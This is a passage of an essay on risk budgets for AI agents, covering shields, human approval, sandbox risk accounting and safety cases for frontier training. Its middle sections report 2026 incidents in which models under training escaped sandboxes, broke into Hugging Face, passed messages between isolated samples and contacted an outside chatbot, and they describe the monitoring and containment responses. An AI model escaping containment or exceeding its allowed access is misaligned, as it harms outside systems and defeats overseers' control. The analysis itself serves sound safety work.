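Two permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the agent switches off the backups at 2 pm and overwrites a file at 3 pm. The mask allows each step, but together they destroy the only good copy. A shield handles such sequences. Its designer writes a rule such as "always keep one complete copy" in a formal language and supplies a model of how the shop's systems behave. The shield works out which actions could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent, and blocks them or substitutes safe ones. Here it blocks the overwrite. If the shop's own software overwrites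 the file every hour, the shield has to stop the agent from switching off the backups, because after that the agent can't prevent the loss.

Wachi and colleagues also describe a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel in which the agent must always be able to return to its safe starting state. This requirement is a good test for the edits in the log. Like a shield, the method protects people during learning only to the extent that its model matches the real system. If the backup is corrupt and nobody has tried restoring it, the model will classify a permanent loss as a reversible edit.

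The last safeguard is a person who must approve each irreversible step. If silence counts as a refusal, the shop can be sure from the first day that no such step happens without approval. Approved steps may still be unsafe, because the reviewer in this example may miss one leaked password in ten. Asking about everything would probably make the reviewer miss more, since 300 requests at a minute each would take five hours, and few people would still be reading carefully at the end. The theorems on asking for help show that an agent can ask less often over time, but only if the mentor is safe and the answers carry over to similar cases.

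### Exploring in a sandbox at no charge

The agent could write 1,000 versions of a bug fix in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop's software, and, as in Progressive Risk Vesting, count a risk of 20 in a million against its budget only for the version it publishes. Counting the sandbox work as zero risk assumes that the agent can't cause the catastrophe from there. If reading customer records is itself the harm, a test copy that contains those records isn't a sandbox, even without a network connection.

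Let $q$ be the chance that a session reaches a real system, and $h$ the chance that an escape then causes the catastrophe. The correct charge for the session is

$$q \times h$$

If $q$ is 1 in 100,000 and $h$ is 1 in 100, each session should count as a 1 in 10 million risk. Even at that low risk, 10,000 sessions a year would use the shop's whole risk budget before the agent had published anything.

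$q$ also depends on the agent's training, not just on the sandbox. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever completes the task, so if a way out of the sandbox helps, training can strengthen the agent's tendency to look for one. Escapes aren't independent either, because a gap in one session is usually open in all of them. An operator who doesn't count sandbox sessions against the budget will run more of them, which gives the agent more chances to find a gap.

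### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation gained internet access, broke into systems at the AI model host Hugging Face, and reached a limited amount of private data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Anthropic's Claude models breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

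OpenAI first stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). During the pause, its engineers strengthened the isolation and attacked it to find weaknesses.

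It failed again within weeks. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. So $q$ was still above zero after a serious failure, a costly repair and deliberate testing.

Isolation also failed between training samples. Asianet Newsable lists a case in which OpenAI's models used a shared internal service to pass requests and answers between samples that should have been separate.

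Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it decided this independently of any safety incident, so the delay isn't evidence of how a developer responds to an escape.

By November, OpenAI no longer considered sandboxing sufficient. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it concludes that it should also train frontier models with no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models now try to break out of the research systems so that engineers can find the gaps first. This testing is sensible, but it shows only that the systems can contain the models OpenAI already has.

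The second line of defence is to notice an escape and stop it. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. An alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when they had broken into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the September case, the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. A system called Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests from frontier research models until it recovers, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

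The replay is encouraging, but it overstates how well the monitoring works, because the engineers already knew what the July attack looked like. Stopping a model after an escape lowers $h$, but not to zero. If monitoring prevented 99 catastrophes in 100, the charge in the example would fall from 1 in 10 million per session to 1 in a billion. Thirty hours was enough time in July, but an escaped agent that already had a production password could delete a table in a second.

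### What developers now require before risky training

Developers have begun to treat training itself as needing permission. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* called for safeguards during development once a model reached a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company planned to release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

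Ideally these documents would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term for a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI called it an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

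The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
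4. If a priority alert arrives during the run and nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, such as a fresh security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

Developers should also set thresholds that block a run when a model recognises too often that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines it describes cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

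This procedure is closest to a per-event limit, with one training run as the event. Some conditions are numerical, such as an earlier rule from August that teams should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But the reported guidelines set no numerical limit on a run's harm or probability of catastrophe, so three senior people could approve very different risks without breaking any rule.

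They aren't a risk budget either, because nothing accumulates from one run to the next. A safety case could supply the missing figure, a risk charge for each run. In a 2024 discussion of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that one should ideally establish "a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying a system. If that bound were 0.1% for each run, 50 runs a year could carry a total risk of up to 5%, so whoever reviews the 50th case would need to see the total of the bounds for the other 49.

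OpenAI's later proposal for the whole industry uses capability thresholds instead. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed threshold. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. These thresholds mark when a developer should stop and check but, like other capability limits, do not track accumulated risk.

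Outsiders have started to check some of these arguments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will first examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Outside checks matter because employees may have little power to stop a test. According to DT Next, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the July attack that the company wasn't monitoring models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time.

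### Learning forgone

Strict limits slow research and add to its costs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, and some work stayed on hold for longer. More time doesn't make up for training without live internet access, because the model will still meet the real internet for the first time after training, when its mistakes affect customers.

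In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi accepts part of this case. He argues that the right amount of expected damage from experiments and training is not zero, as long as the damage is well within the developer's ability to pay and the developer does pay. He also quotes Sean Heelan's stricter view that a laboratory may train this way only if it can guarantee no interference with public infrastructure or other businesses. Heelan regards any difficulty in giving that guarantee as the laboratory's problem.

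Money can compensate for some harms, as when the retailer refunded customers who had paid too much. A developer whose agent overloads a company's website for an hour can cover the lost sales, so a harm budget would suit that damage. But the people who bear the risk never agreed to it, and no payment makes private data private again. thezvi himself requires that the damage have a limit, and he treats training that might "wreck the internet" differently. Once an agent escapes, the governor can no longer count the damage, so the developer can't promise in advance how much it will owe.

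An agent can do much of its learning without taking the dangerous action. The shop's agent can't delete production data, but it can propose deletions and learn from what staff decide. If staff agree with 3,000 independent proposals in a row, then by the rule of three the rate of wrong proposals is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If every wrong deletion were a catastrophe, a single deletion at that rate could still use the shop's entire risk budget for a year, which is 1,000 in a million.

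The owner could then let the agent hide a table for 30 days before staff erase it. If at most 1 in 100 wrongly hidden tables would go unnoticed for that long, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the charge falls to 10 in a million, half the charge for publishing a bug fix. The owner could then replace the prohibition with a risk charge without the agent having deleted any records by trial and error. The charge would apply only to tables like those in the 3,000 proposals, so a request to remove the main customer table would still go to the staff.
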